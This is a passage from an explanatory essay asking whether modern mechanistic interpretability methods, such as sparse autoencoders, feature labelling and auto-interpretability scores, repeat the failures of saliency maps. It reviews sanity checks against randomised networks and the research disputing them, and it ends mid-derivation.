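# Do Modern Interpretability Methods Repeat the Failures of Saliency Maps?

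## What went wrong with saliency maps, and what replaced them?

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what neural networks have learned and why they produce the outputs they do. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic, and a training procedure adjusts its multipliers, called weights, over many examples until the answers come out right. Engineers choose the procedure but not the individual weights, and nobody can tell what the network has learned by reading them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that this is true of AI in general, since people specify how models learn but not what they learn. For example, a hospital might want to know whether its scan classifier relies on the lesion or on a stray mark in the corner of the film, and an accuracy score can't settle that.

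For much of the 2010s, the usual way to explain a model's output was a saliency map, a heatmap that scores each part of an input by its supposed influence on the output. For example, when a network labels a photo "junco" (a small North American bird), the map might highlight the area around the head and beak. Saliency maps are the visual form of feature attribution, which includes any method that divides credit for an output among the parts of the input.

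In 2018, researchers at Google Brain randomized the weights of several networks and found that some of the best-known saliency maps hardly changed. Much of the field has since moved to methods that work directly with a network's internals, and people now argue over whether those methods have the same faults.

### A heatmap from a derivative

The simplest saliency map comes from *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013). The paper starts with a simple kind of model, which might score an image for the class "bird" by multiplying each pixel's brightness by a fixed weight and adding the results. The weights explain the score, because changing a pixel with a large weight changes the score a lot.

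A deep network is nothing like that simple. But close to any one image, a straight-line approximation describes its behaviour well enough for tiny changes, and the weights of that approximation are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels:

$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}, \qquad M_{ij} = |w_{ij}|$$

Here $S_c$ is the network's score for class $c$, $I_0$ is the given image and $M$ is the map. For colour images, Simonyan and colleagues took the largest value across the colour channels. A single backward pass, which is also used in training, computes all the derivatives at once, so the map takes very little computation.

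Suppose a grey image has four pixels, and brightening each one by 0.01 in turn changes the network's "bird" score by +0.04, −0.06, 0 and +0.01. Dividing by 0.01 gives gradients of 4, −6, 0 and 1. The saliency map drops the minus sign, so the second pixel appears brightest even though brightening it lowers the "bird" score. The gradients also hold only for small changes. They don't show what would happen if a pixel went black, or how the network uses that pixel to reach its answer.

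Simonyan and colleagues tested their maps in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, where a program has to draw a box around the object in an image. They used a colour-segmentation step to turn the maps into object outlines, and their error rate was 46.4 percent. The winner, which had trained on the task, got 29.9 percent. But the maps beat the 50.0 percent that the same group's purpose-built system had scored a year earlier, even though their network had learned from image labels alone. This is a good result for locating objects, but it is a weaker check on an explanation because it only confirms that the maps highlight the places a person would point to.

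Researchers distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it looks to a person regardless of what the model does, from its faithfulness, which is how well it matches the computation the model performs. The localisation contest measured something close to plausibility.

### Five years of better-looking pictures

Also in 2013, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus traced the patterns that excite a network's internal units back to the image, and covered up parts of photos to see when the classification suffered. They argued in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) that without understanding how networks work, building better ones comes down to trial and error.

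Variations on the gradient followed quickly. Gradient × input multiplies each derivative by the pixel's own brightness. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image. Grad-CAM takes gradients at the last convolutional layer and gives a coarser map. Guided backpropagation sets negative values to zero on the backward pass, which makes the maps crisp. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients on a path from a baseline, a blank image that represents "absence", to the real image. LIME and SHAP came from outside the gradient family and also worked on other kinds of data. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes this whole thread of research as driven by the question of why a model made a particular decision.

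Saliency methods became the best-known interpretability methods partly because machine learning at the time was mostly image classification. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) recall this in *Mechanistic?*, adding that interpretability mostly meant highlighting pixels. Even at ICML 2020, more than three times as many papers cited the main computer vision conference as cited any of the main language conferences. Researchers working on text sometimes borrowed saliency methods, but they had other tools.

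Researchers had no good way to choose among saliency maps. They couldn't check a map against the pixels the network relied on, because if they had known those pixels, they wouldn't have needed the map. So they preferred the maps that looked right.

### Scramble the network and look again

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a test that doesn't require knowing the correct explanation. They compared the maps from a trained network with the maps from a copy whose weights were random. If the maps explain what the trained network has learned, the two sets should differ, because the random copy has learned nothing. The copy is a null model, meaning it lacks the structure the researcher is looking for, so a sound method should not find that structure in it.

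They ran the test in two ways. In the cascading version, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output end and working down, and redrew the map at each stage. This took 17 stages for Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. In the other version, they randomized one layer at a time and kept the rest intact. They also tested smaller networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Fashion MNIST, its clothing equivalent. To avoid judging by eye, they measured how similar the maps were, for instance by rank correlation, which compares how two maps rank the pixels.

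In a further test, Adebayo and colleagues randomly shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7, and trained a new network until it matched more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels. Such a network has memorised the random labels and does no better than chance on new images. In their example of CT scans, an explanation that stays the same when diagnoses are assigned at random does not explain the link between scan and diagnosis.

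The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed a great deal. Guided backpropagation and its hybrid with Grad-CAM failed because their maps for Inception v3 stayed the same however much of the network the researchers randomized. Guided backpropagation did slightly better on the label test, where its maps changed but still marked most of the digit as relevant.

Integrated gradients and gradient × input gave intermediate results. A viewer could still make out the junco in their maps after several stages of scrambling the network. Rank correlation with the original maps also remained high when the researchers ignored plus and minus signs. When they included the signs, it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were scrambled, so maps that looked the same no longer meant the same thing. The review *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) emphasizes that some metrics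 could distinguish the trained network from the scrambled one in cases where a person looking at the maps could not.

The bird survives in gradient × input maps because the method multiplies the gradient by the image itself. If we replace the gradient 4, −6, 0, 1 in the four-pixel image with random numbers of similar size and multiply by the brightness again, the 0.9 pixel will tend to come out strong and the 0.1 pixel weak, whatever the network has learned. On MNIST, the background is exactly zero, so it always stays blank and the digit stands out.

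Network architecture can have a similar effect without any multiplication. Adebayo and colleagues analyzed a tiny network with one 3×3 filter, a rule that passes positive values and blocks negative ones, and a sum at the end. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby filter positions are switched on. Across a flat patch of sky, the same positions are on everywhere, so the gradient is constant. At an outline, the pattern changes and a line appears in the map. An ordinary edge detector, which uses no model or training data, produced pictures that closely resembled the maps that failed.

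### The dispute over the tests

Criticism began before the full paper was out, in response to a workshop version, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). In *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of integrated gradients, objected that the analysis ignored the signs of the attributions and included pixels that always get zero. Integrated gradients gives zero to any pixel that matches its baseline, and nearly 80 percent of a typical MNIST image is black, like the baseline. Two maps that share that many zeros will correlate highly no matter which networks they come from. When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs, the correlation dropped to zero. When they ignored the signs but excluded the black pixels, it was about 0.4, roughly the same as they got from multiplying one image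 by two unrelated sets of random numbers.

This criticism is fair, and the full paper gives the correlations both with and without signs. But the criticism doesn't show that the pictures are reliable. Sundararajan and Taly acknowledge that people look at the visualisation, not the numbers, and they say they haven't shown the methods to be trustworthy.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) confirmed that multiplying by the input was the source of the problem. When Narine Kokhlikyan and colleagues recomputed integrated gradients and several related methods without that step, the maps became sensitive to scrambled weights. Passing the sanity checks had already become a selling point by 2019. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) presents modified versions of existing methods in which the faint trace of the bird, or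 of a handwritten 3, mostly disappears from the map.

The more serious objections concern the test itself. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that an MNIST image contains only a digit. A random network's map may well highlight the digit, and so should a correct map of a trained network, so similar maps aren't evidence against the method. Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks where a correct map of a trained network should look different from a map of an untrained one. In one task, they pasted together pairs of small photos, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. For a network trained on these pairs to about 77 percent accuracy, the maps highlighted only the espresso, while for an untrained network they highlighted both photos. Guided backpropagation did as well as the plain gradient here. Yona and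 Greenfeld accept that a method that ignores the model is useless for explaining it, but they argue that the test's result depends on the task, and that with better tasks the test no longer distinguishes between the methods.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) argues that a bad method can easily pass these checks and a faithful one can appear to fail. Pure noise passes best of all because two noise maps have nothing in common, and plain gradients in deep networks are rather noisy. A faithful method can appear to fail because scrambling the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake in an image, no classifier on top of them can, so a good map should leave the lake dark before and after scrambling. In ResNet-34, whose skip connections carry signals past each block of layers, scrambling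 one layer left the output scores largely unchanged, so a faithful map should have changed little too.

Binder and colleagues also covered the highest-scoring regions of 1,000 ImageNet photos with blurred patches and measured how fast the network's confidence fell. Guided backpropagation, the method that had failed so badly, clearly beat the plain gradient. Binder and colleagues admit that blurring pushes images off-distribution, outside the range of images the model normally processes, so the network's response to them may not reveal much about its response to ordinary images.

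Their advice to treat randomisation as a yes-or-no check, and never as a way to rank methods, seems right. Nobody in this dispute denies that a method can't explain a network if its output doesn't depend on the network. But passing the test is easy, and a failure is a reason to re-examine the task. The test has lasted in this limited role. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which introduces a newer kind of image classifier, still randomises the classifier's blocks one after another and plots how the maps degrade.

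People now judge newer methods against four failures of saliency maps. First, researchers treated plausible heatmaps as evidence. If a heatmap highlighted the bird in an image, they took that as proof that the network had relied on the bird. Second, validation was weak, and it took about five years for comparison with a random network to become a standard check. Third, researchers introduced methods faster than anyone could compare them, and different methods often gave different explanations of the same prediction. Fourth, people could distort the heatmaps by altering the input.

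### A new name for a different kind of work

By Chris Olah's account, which Saphra and Wiegreffe quote, many of his colleagues at Google Brain had become deeply sceptical of saliency maps. On a walk shortly before he left, a senior colleague told him matter-of-factly that "all interpretability is bullshit". Olah chose the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" to persuade such people to give his own work a second look. The term first appeared in public in 2020, in a series of articles from OpenAI, where he had gone to lead the interpretability team.

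A saliency map relates a network's input to its output and skips everything between. Olah's team wanted instead to understand how the network's weights add up to an algorithm. Their opening article made three claims that it labelled speculative. Two of them, according to *a technical primer on mechanistic interpretability*, are that the basic units of a network are features, which correspond to directions among its internal numbers, and that weights join these features into circuits that people can study rigorously. A 2021 report from Anthropic, where several of the team had moved by then, compared the job to reverse engineering a compiled program into readable source code.

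Sharkey and colleagues describe the shift as moving from asking why a model made one decision to asking how it solves a whole class of problems. Barez and colleagues call a method mechanistic only if it deals with a model's internals and involves making causal claims, which requires intervening on the model and observing the effect instead of noting a correlation. Plenty of work called mechanistic doesn't meet that standard. Saphra and Wiegreffe count four uses of the term, the broadest of which covers all AI interpretability research.

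They also question some of the novelty of the circuits programme. It was new in computer vision, but when it moved to language models around 2021, researchers there had been examining internal representations for years and had already argued at length over correlation and causation. Barez and colleagues add that the newer methods, like saliency maps, often rely on intuitive plausibility rather than rigorous testing.

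### The parts of a language model

Most of the newer work concerns transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It does this through a stack of layers, each of which does some computation and passes on the result. Activations are the numbers a network computes at an internal layer for a given input. They change with every prompt, unlike the network's weights, which stay fixed after training.

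Each token has its own list of numbers, often thousands long, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this list, computes a result and adds it back in, so a much later layer can use information written by an early one.

Attention is the step that moves information between tokens. In "The cat that chased the dogs was tired", a model needs to connect "was" to "cat", and attention lets the later position draw on the earlier one. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel, and each head assigns a weight to every earlier token. These weights can be drawn as a heatmap, and for a while researchers read them much as they had read saliency maps. Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace challenged this reading in 2019. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), they found that attention weights often fail to match other measures of a token's importance, and that quite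 different weights can produce the same output. The guide recommends using attention pictures only as a source of hypotheses.

### The tools

The obvious way to study a network, looking at what activates each neuron, works badly because a typical neuron is polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated things. The same guide gives the hypothetical example of a neuron that fires for the colour blue, academic citations and the word "the".

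A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is an attempt to unmix them. It is a small separate network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active units out of a very large set. If the activation $x$ is a list of 1,000 numbers, the autoencoder might have 30,000 units, of which perhaps 50 are on at a time. In a common version,

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

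where $f$ holds the strengths of the units, ReLU turns negative values to zero and $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt activation. Training penalises the gap between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ and, at the same time, penalises having too many units on. Each learned unit, together with the direction it writes into $\hat{x}$, is an SAE feature. (It is not an input feature, such as a pixel or a token.) The hope is that one feature will stand for one idea.

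To find out what a feature stands for, researchers collect the passages that activate it most and write a description, or have a language model write one. The auto-interpretability score measures how well a language model can predict where the feature will be active using only that description.

To build a probe, a researcher chooses a property in advance, such as whether a word is a noun, collects activations for many labelled examples, and trains a simple classifier to predict the property from them. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain that information. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a probe can detect a property without revealing the computation that uses it, an attention map can highlight a token without identifying what information it carries, and a saliency map can show sensitivity without revealing a mechanism.

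Activation patching intervenes directly on a model's activations. For example, a researcher runs a model on "The Colosseum is in the city of", which should lead to "Rome". They then run it again, but replace the activation at one layer and one token with the one recorded from "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". If the answer changes to "Paris", the swapped-in activation carried something that determines the city. Ablation removes a component's contribution instead of changing it, and the researcher has to choose a baseline to put in its place, such as zero or an average over many inputs.

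A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers think produces a particular behaviour. The standard example involves induction heads. Given the sequence "ABABA", one attention head helps mark which token came before which, and another uses this to find the previous "A" and the "B" that followed it, so the model predicts "B". Saphra and Wiegreffe note that even this well-known circuit covers only part of the path from input to output.

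Since 2024 researchers have also built circuits out of learned features. A transcoder is a sparse network trained to reproduce a layer's output from its input, whereas a sparse autoencoder only reconstructs the activations at one point. A cross-layer transcoder also helps reproduce the outputs of later layers. Researchers can replace parts of the model with transcoders and then draw an attribution graph, which shows the linear influences among the tokens, transcoder features and output for a single prompt.

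The word "attribution" appears in this toolbox because its methods again use gradients, the basis of the 2013 heatmap. Researchers now apply them to internal activations as well as to pixels and tokens. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that the community has given up its founding aim of keeping mechanistic work separate from saliency.

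## Is a readable sparse autoencoder feature better evidence than a plausible heatmap?

A saliency map is easy to read because anyone can see whether it highlights the bird in a photo. A sparse autoencoder produces thousands of units, each with an activation for every token, and someone has to work out what each unit responds to. So when a paper reports a feature for sarcasm or for Paris, the strength of the evidence depends on how accurately that label describes what the unit responds to.

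### What the training rewards

SAE training combines its two penalties into a single quantity and makes that as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f\rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared error between the activation $x$ and its reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The second is the sum of the unit strengths $f$ times $\lambda$, which the researcher picks. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) sets out this standard form, in which each unit's output direction has a fixed length. Otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions, without making anything sparser.

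Suppose an SAE can rebuild an activation with one unit at strength 5 and a squared error of 2, or with six units whose strengths add up to 8 and a squared error of 0.5. If $\lambda$ is 1, the single unit has the lower loss, at 7 compared with 8.5. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the six units have the lower loss, at 1.3 compared with 2.5.

Neither the reconstruction term nor the sparsity term in a sparse autoencoder's loss measures whether a feature is meaningful. Training will keep a feature that helps reconstruct activations with a low sparsity penalty, whether it is active only on mentions of Paris or on an odd mixture of inputs nobody could name.

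### Naming a feature from its strongest examples

The usual method for naming features comes from OpenAI's 2023 paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, which studied neurons rather than sparse autoencoder features. GPT-4 read passages that activated a neuron in GPT-2, a much smaller model, and wrote a short explanation of what they had in common. Most of the 307,200 explanations scored poorly, and humans wrote better ones.

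In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) used one language model to describe the SAE features of another. They ran the model under study on 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they gave the describing model 40 snippets of 32 tokens, with the active tokens highlighted, and asked for a description. They estimated the cost at about $200 per million features.

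A readable label can mislead because people see a theme in almost any list of top examples. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied one of Google's early language models. Among sentences from the question site Quora, those that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, the top sentences described historical events and began with dates. In novels, they were about people taking things out of coats and briefcases. Anyone who looked at only one collection would have given the neuron a clear label that failed on the others.

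Bolukbasi and colleagues then had two annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set was random or contained top examples. Both found a pattern for 80 percent of the neurons and only 14 percent of the random sets, but they also found one for 82 percent of random directions. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences that lie farthest along any direction tend to resemble each other. The study tested neurons and random directions in one model, not directions that an SAE learned from the activations. But people who label SAE features read the same kind of list, so finding a pattern in it is also weak evidence that the feature is meaningful.

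Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) ran into this problem in *Circuit Tracing*, where they could check their labels while studying how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers. They used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features people label in much the same way as SAE features. There are only 10,000 ways to add two numbers from 0 to 99, so they could run every sum and plot where each feature was active. They admit to "numerous mistakes" in the labels they wrote from dataset examples alone. For instance, they thought one feature detected sums ending in 5, when it detected a number ending in 6 together with a number ending in 9. Both labels fit in ordinary text, because a 5 follows either way. The full plot separates them because it includes sums like 27 + 68, which ends in 5 but doesn't add a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

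Ameisen and colleagues suspect that labels are much worse for features that mark shades of refusal, where nobody can list every case. They also say imperfect labels still helped them find real structure, and that they trusted human labels more than automated ones.

### How well people can predict a unit

Vision researchers had already tested what people learn from top examples. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues showed people images that strongly activate a unit in an image classifier, then asked them which of two new photos would activate it more. Participants chose correctly 92 percent of the time when they had seen ordinary photos and 82 percent when they had seen feature visualisations, which are synthetic images generated to excite a unit as much as possible. Guessing would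 give 50 percent. The researchers had included the ordinary photos only as a simple baseline.

A follow-up, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, 2021), asked people to predict how covering a patch of an image would change a unit's activation. They were right 68 percent of the time with feature visualisations and 60 percent with no help.

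Both studies used test images that were easy or nearly so. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine models. People were right about 80 percent of the time when the test photos came from the extremes of a unit's range. With photos from the 99th percentile, performance fell sharply, and people shown feature visualisations were close to guessing. The units' activations tapered off smoothly, so the photos that produced weaker activations didn't seem to belong to a separate behaviour. People had learned what activates a unit most strongly but little about the rest of its range. These were ordinary units in image classifiers, but labels for SAE features have the same weakness.

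### Turning a label into a prediction

Auto-interpretability scores are supposed to catch bad labels. There are several kinds, and in each a language model acts as the judge.

In simulation, the judge predicts how strongly the feature is active on each token. The score is the correlation between the true strengths $a$ and the predicted strengths $\hat{a}$:

$$r=\frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

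In detection, the judge decides whether the feature is active anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the judge decides whether they fit the label. Paulo and colleagues estimate that each method costs at most a fifth as much as simulation. SAEBench, a common set of tests for SAEs, uses a form of detection and reports the share of passages the judge gets right.

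Suppose a feature responds to any order to leave a place, but the three examples that activate it most strongly all involve hurricanes, so the labeller writes "hurricane evacuations".

| Passages | Activation | Does the label fit? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 about hurricane evacuations | 9, 8, 8 | yes |
| 5 about other evacuations (wildfire, gas leak and so on) | 4, 3, 2, 2, 1 | no |
| 8 about unrelated things | 0 | no |

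If the detection test uses only the top three passages and three unrelated ones, the judge gets all six right. If it uses all sixteen, the judge misses the five weaker passages and gets 11 right, or 69 percent. For simulation, if each passage is treated as a single token and the judge predicts 10 for the hurricane passages and 0 for the rest, the correlation is 0.92, even though the label misses most of the passages where the feature is active. The largest values dominate the correlation, so the five misses hardly affect it.

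Paulo and colleagues found this pattern in real features. Labels that a model wrote from the strongest examples were concise and specific but less accurate on weaker activations. Labels written from examples across the whole activation range were more accurate on those but sometimes too broad to be informative.

A label can also be too broad or too narrow and still get a perfect score. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, imagine a neuron that responds to pets and a test set with two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. If the score is the share of photos activating the neuron that fit the label, "animal" scores as high as "pet". If it is the share of photos fitting the label that activate the neuron, "dog" scores as high as "pet". A better score divides the number of photos that both fit the label and activate the neuron by the number that do either.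 Then "pet" gets 1, "dog" gets 0.67 and "animal" gets 0.5.

They turned this into two sanity checks, inspired by the tests that Adebayo and colleagues ran on saliency maps. One randomly deletes half of a correct label's matches, and the other adds false ones. A sound score should fall in both checks, but only 5 of the 18 scores they tested passed. Correlation passed on a full dataset but failed with the usual shortcut of mixing top examples with random ones. Random passages are poor at exposing a label that is too broad, because a passage about tax law, for example, doesn't help decide between "pet" and "animal". EleutherAI, the research group behind Paulo's pipeline, has also pointed out this weakness.

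### Can a bad label get a good score?

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found that a simple rule could do well on a popular fuzzing test without using the label. The test comes from Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features. Its active examples are 17-token windows usually centered on the token where the feature is strongest, and its inactive examples almost never have the middle token marked. So Chen's rule answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on active and inactive examples, was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the labels.

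Chen had to reconstruct the marks because the site doesn't store them. Under a different assumption about where the marks fell, the rule got 0.880, and its lead was no longer statistically significant. In the few cases that could show whether the judges used the shortcut, they also rarely seemed to. Still, a high score is poor evidence for the label if a rule can pass the test without it.

Chen's other test was more encouraging. On windows cut at random places from ordinary web text, a commercial model called Jev reached a simulation score of 0.331 with the correct labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. The labels do carry information, though less than the scores on the websites suggest. (The shuffled labels serve as a null model; Chen also notes that scores come out high for SAEs trained on random transformers.)

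Scores also depend on how researchers run the test. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) varied the text collection, the random sample of examples, the model that wrote the labels and the wording of the labels. Together, these choices affected scores more than SAE design did. For simulation on the smaller of the two models tested, the random sample alone accounted for 59 percent of the variance, and SAE design for less than 7 percent. Average scores stayed fairly steady, but the scores of individual features varied so much that the ten best features on one sample did not reliably overlap with the ten best on another.

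The choice of labelling text matters for the BERT illusion. Paulo and colleagues report that it makes little difference to overall scores whether this text matches the text used to train the SAE. In the later study, however, the scores of individual features varied widely even between two collections of general web text.

Van der Ben and colleagues also conclude that fuzzing is unreliable, because rewording a label changed a feature's score, and that detection is the most stable of the four scores they tried. But when Paulo and colleagues had people rate 81 labels, fuzzing scores matched the human ratings best, with a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. These results are hard to reconcile, though the two groups used different models and different judges, and either difference could explain the gap.

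### Do people agree with the scores?

Several studies from 2026 suggest that a language model is a decent substitute for a human judge. In *C²R* (2026), three annotators did the same task as the judge, GPT-5 mini, on 30 features, and their answers matched its answers 97.3 percent of the time. The resulting scores agreed less closely, with a correlation of 0.74. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts used labels to predict whether features would be active on new passages, and their pooled answers were right for 27 of 30 features. Those features came from the 60 with the highest automatic scores, so the result covers only the highest-scoring labels.

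*From Input to Output* (2026) reports that its automatic scores agreed with one annotator on 38 of 40 features and with the other on 37. But the annotators rated how plausible each interpretation was, and people were misled by judging saliency maps the same way.

Better human studies are possible but expensive. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked raters about photos from across a unit's activation range, not only those that activate it most. They estimate that doing this exhaustively would cost about $600 per label, so they selected the most informative photos. Their raters were wrong about 13 percent of the time. At that rate, a concept that appears in 10 of 1,000 photos would get about 129 false sightings and 9 true ones, so they also needed a way to combine several ratings.

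Even when people and models agree on a feature's label, the feature can stay inactive on much of the text the label describes. A feature labeled "harmful requests", for example, might stay inactive on many harmful requests. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model passages that activate a feature, asked it to write ten similar ones, and checked how many of those activated the feature. Of 1,347 features with an auto-interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 were active on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth. Human raters who didn't know where each passage came from judged 79 percent of the passages that had failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83 percent for the real examples themselves.

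The 82 features are only 6 percent of the high scorers. But Tian and colleagues had filtered out about four-fifths of their original sample, mostly rare features and features that need a long context, and they say this may favour simpler features. They also found that average sensitivity falls as SAEs get wider, while standard interpretability scores tend to rise. One likely reason is that broad features split into narrower ones. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in image models: when two images differ in one attribute, very large SAEs can track the change less well than medium-sized ones.

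### What a label predicts that a heatmap does not

When someone labels a feature "orders to evacuate", they are predicting that it will be active on other evacuation orders and inactive on a recipe. Anyone can check this on ordinary text without disturbing the model. Researchers found the misread addition features and the high-scoring features that miss similar passages this way. A heatmap of a junco gives no prediction about the next photo. Even testing it on the same photo requires blurring or covering pixels, which makes the image unlike the model's training data.

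The label on a sparse autoencoder feature can be tested, which is an advantage over saliency maps, but only if researchers run the test. If a paper shows only ten top passages and a neat name, readers have to trust a plausible picture, much as they did with saliency maps. Reporting the label's scores over the whole range of activations, next to the scores of shuffled labels, gives evidence that the label describes the feature.

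A readable label doesn't necessarily describe the model. Tian and colleagues point out that, unlike neurons, SAE features are learned approximations rather than parts of the model. The plain gradient has faults, but it is a derivative of the model itself.

A label also describes only when a feature is active, not what effect it has. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model write words to do with reputation, although no simple description of the input predicts when it is active. In other cases the input is easy to describe but the effect is unclear. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops, which might make the next word start with a capital letter or might keep count of the sentences. The label "full stops" would score equally well in both cases.

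## Do the newer methods give different answers on trained and random networks?

An accurate label for an SAE feature may still describe a pattern that comes from the text, not from the model's training. Researchers can check this with the random-network test that guided backpropagation failed in 2018.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that, in many settings, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) fitted to random language models got auto-interpretability scores close to those of SAEs fitted to trained ones.

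### Sparse autoencoders on random language models

Heap and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained SAEs on the residual stream at every layer of the smaller models, every second layer of the 1-billion-weight model and every fourth layer of the largest. Each SAE had 64 units for every number in the layer's activation, kept only the 32 strongest on each token, and was trained on 100 million tokens of text.

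They compared five versions of each model. The versions differ in their weights and embeddings, which are the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input.

| Version | Weights | Does a token always enter as the same vector? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | As trained | Yes |
| Step 0 | The model's actual starting weights, before any training | Yes |
| Re-randomised, embeddings included | Random numbers with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix | Yes |
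| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | The same, but the trained embeddings stay in place | Yes |
| Noise control | As trained | No, it enters as a new random vector each time |

The noise control checks the scoring. It gives a word such as "papers" a different random vector each time the word appears, so no feature can respond to it consistently and labels should do no better than chance.

For each SAE, the researchers sampled 100 features. Llama 3.1 70B labeled the features and then judged the labels, mostly by fuzzing. The score is the chance that the judge rates a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

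In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. Detection scores showed the same pattern. The SAEs also reconstructed the activations of the random networks about as well as those of the trained network. The overlap grew with model size, and random networks scored relatively low in small models. Training on a billion tokens or changing the size and sparsity of the SAEs made little difference.

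The auto-interpretability score also did not reflect large differences between SAEs. On the 1-billion-weight model, Heap and colleagues trained very small SAEs, with two units for each number in the activation and only four units active at a time. These reconstructed the activations clearly worse than the standard SAEs but got similar auto-interpretability scores.

### One word or many

The features that Heap and colleagues sampled from the random versions of the largest model suggest where the scores came from. One was active on "papers", another on "trainers", another on "small" and another on "tasks". A label for such a feature is easy to write, and a judge can apply it by looking for the word. (The labelling model still got some wrong. It described one feature as marking people or bodies with authority, when its strongest examples were "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and Tony Stark.)

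To measure this, Heap and colleagues took each feature's strongest examples and worked out how its activation was spread over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of the total that falls on token $t$, the entropy of the feature is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A feature that is active only on "papers" has an entropy of 0. If half of a feature's activation falls on "deadline", a quarter on "tomorrow" and a quarter on "due", its entropy is 1.5. A feature for an idea that people express in many ways should have a higher entropy than a feature for a single word.

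Entropy distinguished the trained models from the random ones, although the scores did not. In the trained models it rose from layer to layer, so later features depended less on any one token. In the random models it was generally lower, and features didn't become more complex with depth. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity*, a larger study covering 3.5 million features in five trained models, also reports this shift, with features for one word and its variants concentrated in the earliest layer.

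High entropy alone does not show learning, because the noise control had the highest entropy. Its features were active on unrelated tokens that no label could predict. In the random versions of the largest model, the more tokens a feature responded to, the less accurately its label predicted its activity. Only the trained version had a group of features that were active on many different tokens and still matched their labels. An average score over 100 features hides this group, because a feature for "papers" and a feature for future deadlines can both score 0.9.

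### How text survives random weights

Random networks can produce readable features because they pass on structure that is already in the text. Heap and colleagues show this for the simplest case, a single multiplication by a weight matrix. Suppose an input vector is

$$x = Dz + \varepsilon$$

where $z$ is a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, that records what is present in the input. Each column of $D$ is the direction for one item on the list, and $\varepsilon$ is a little noise. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

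$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

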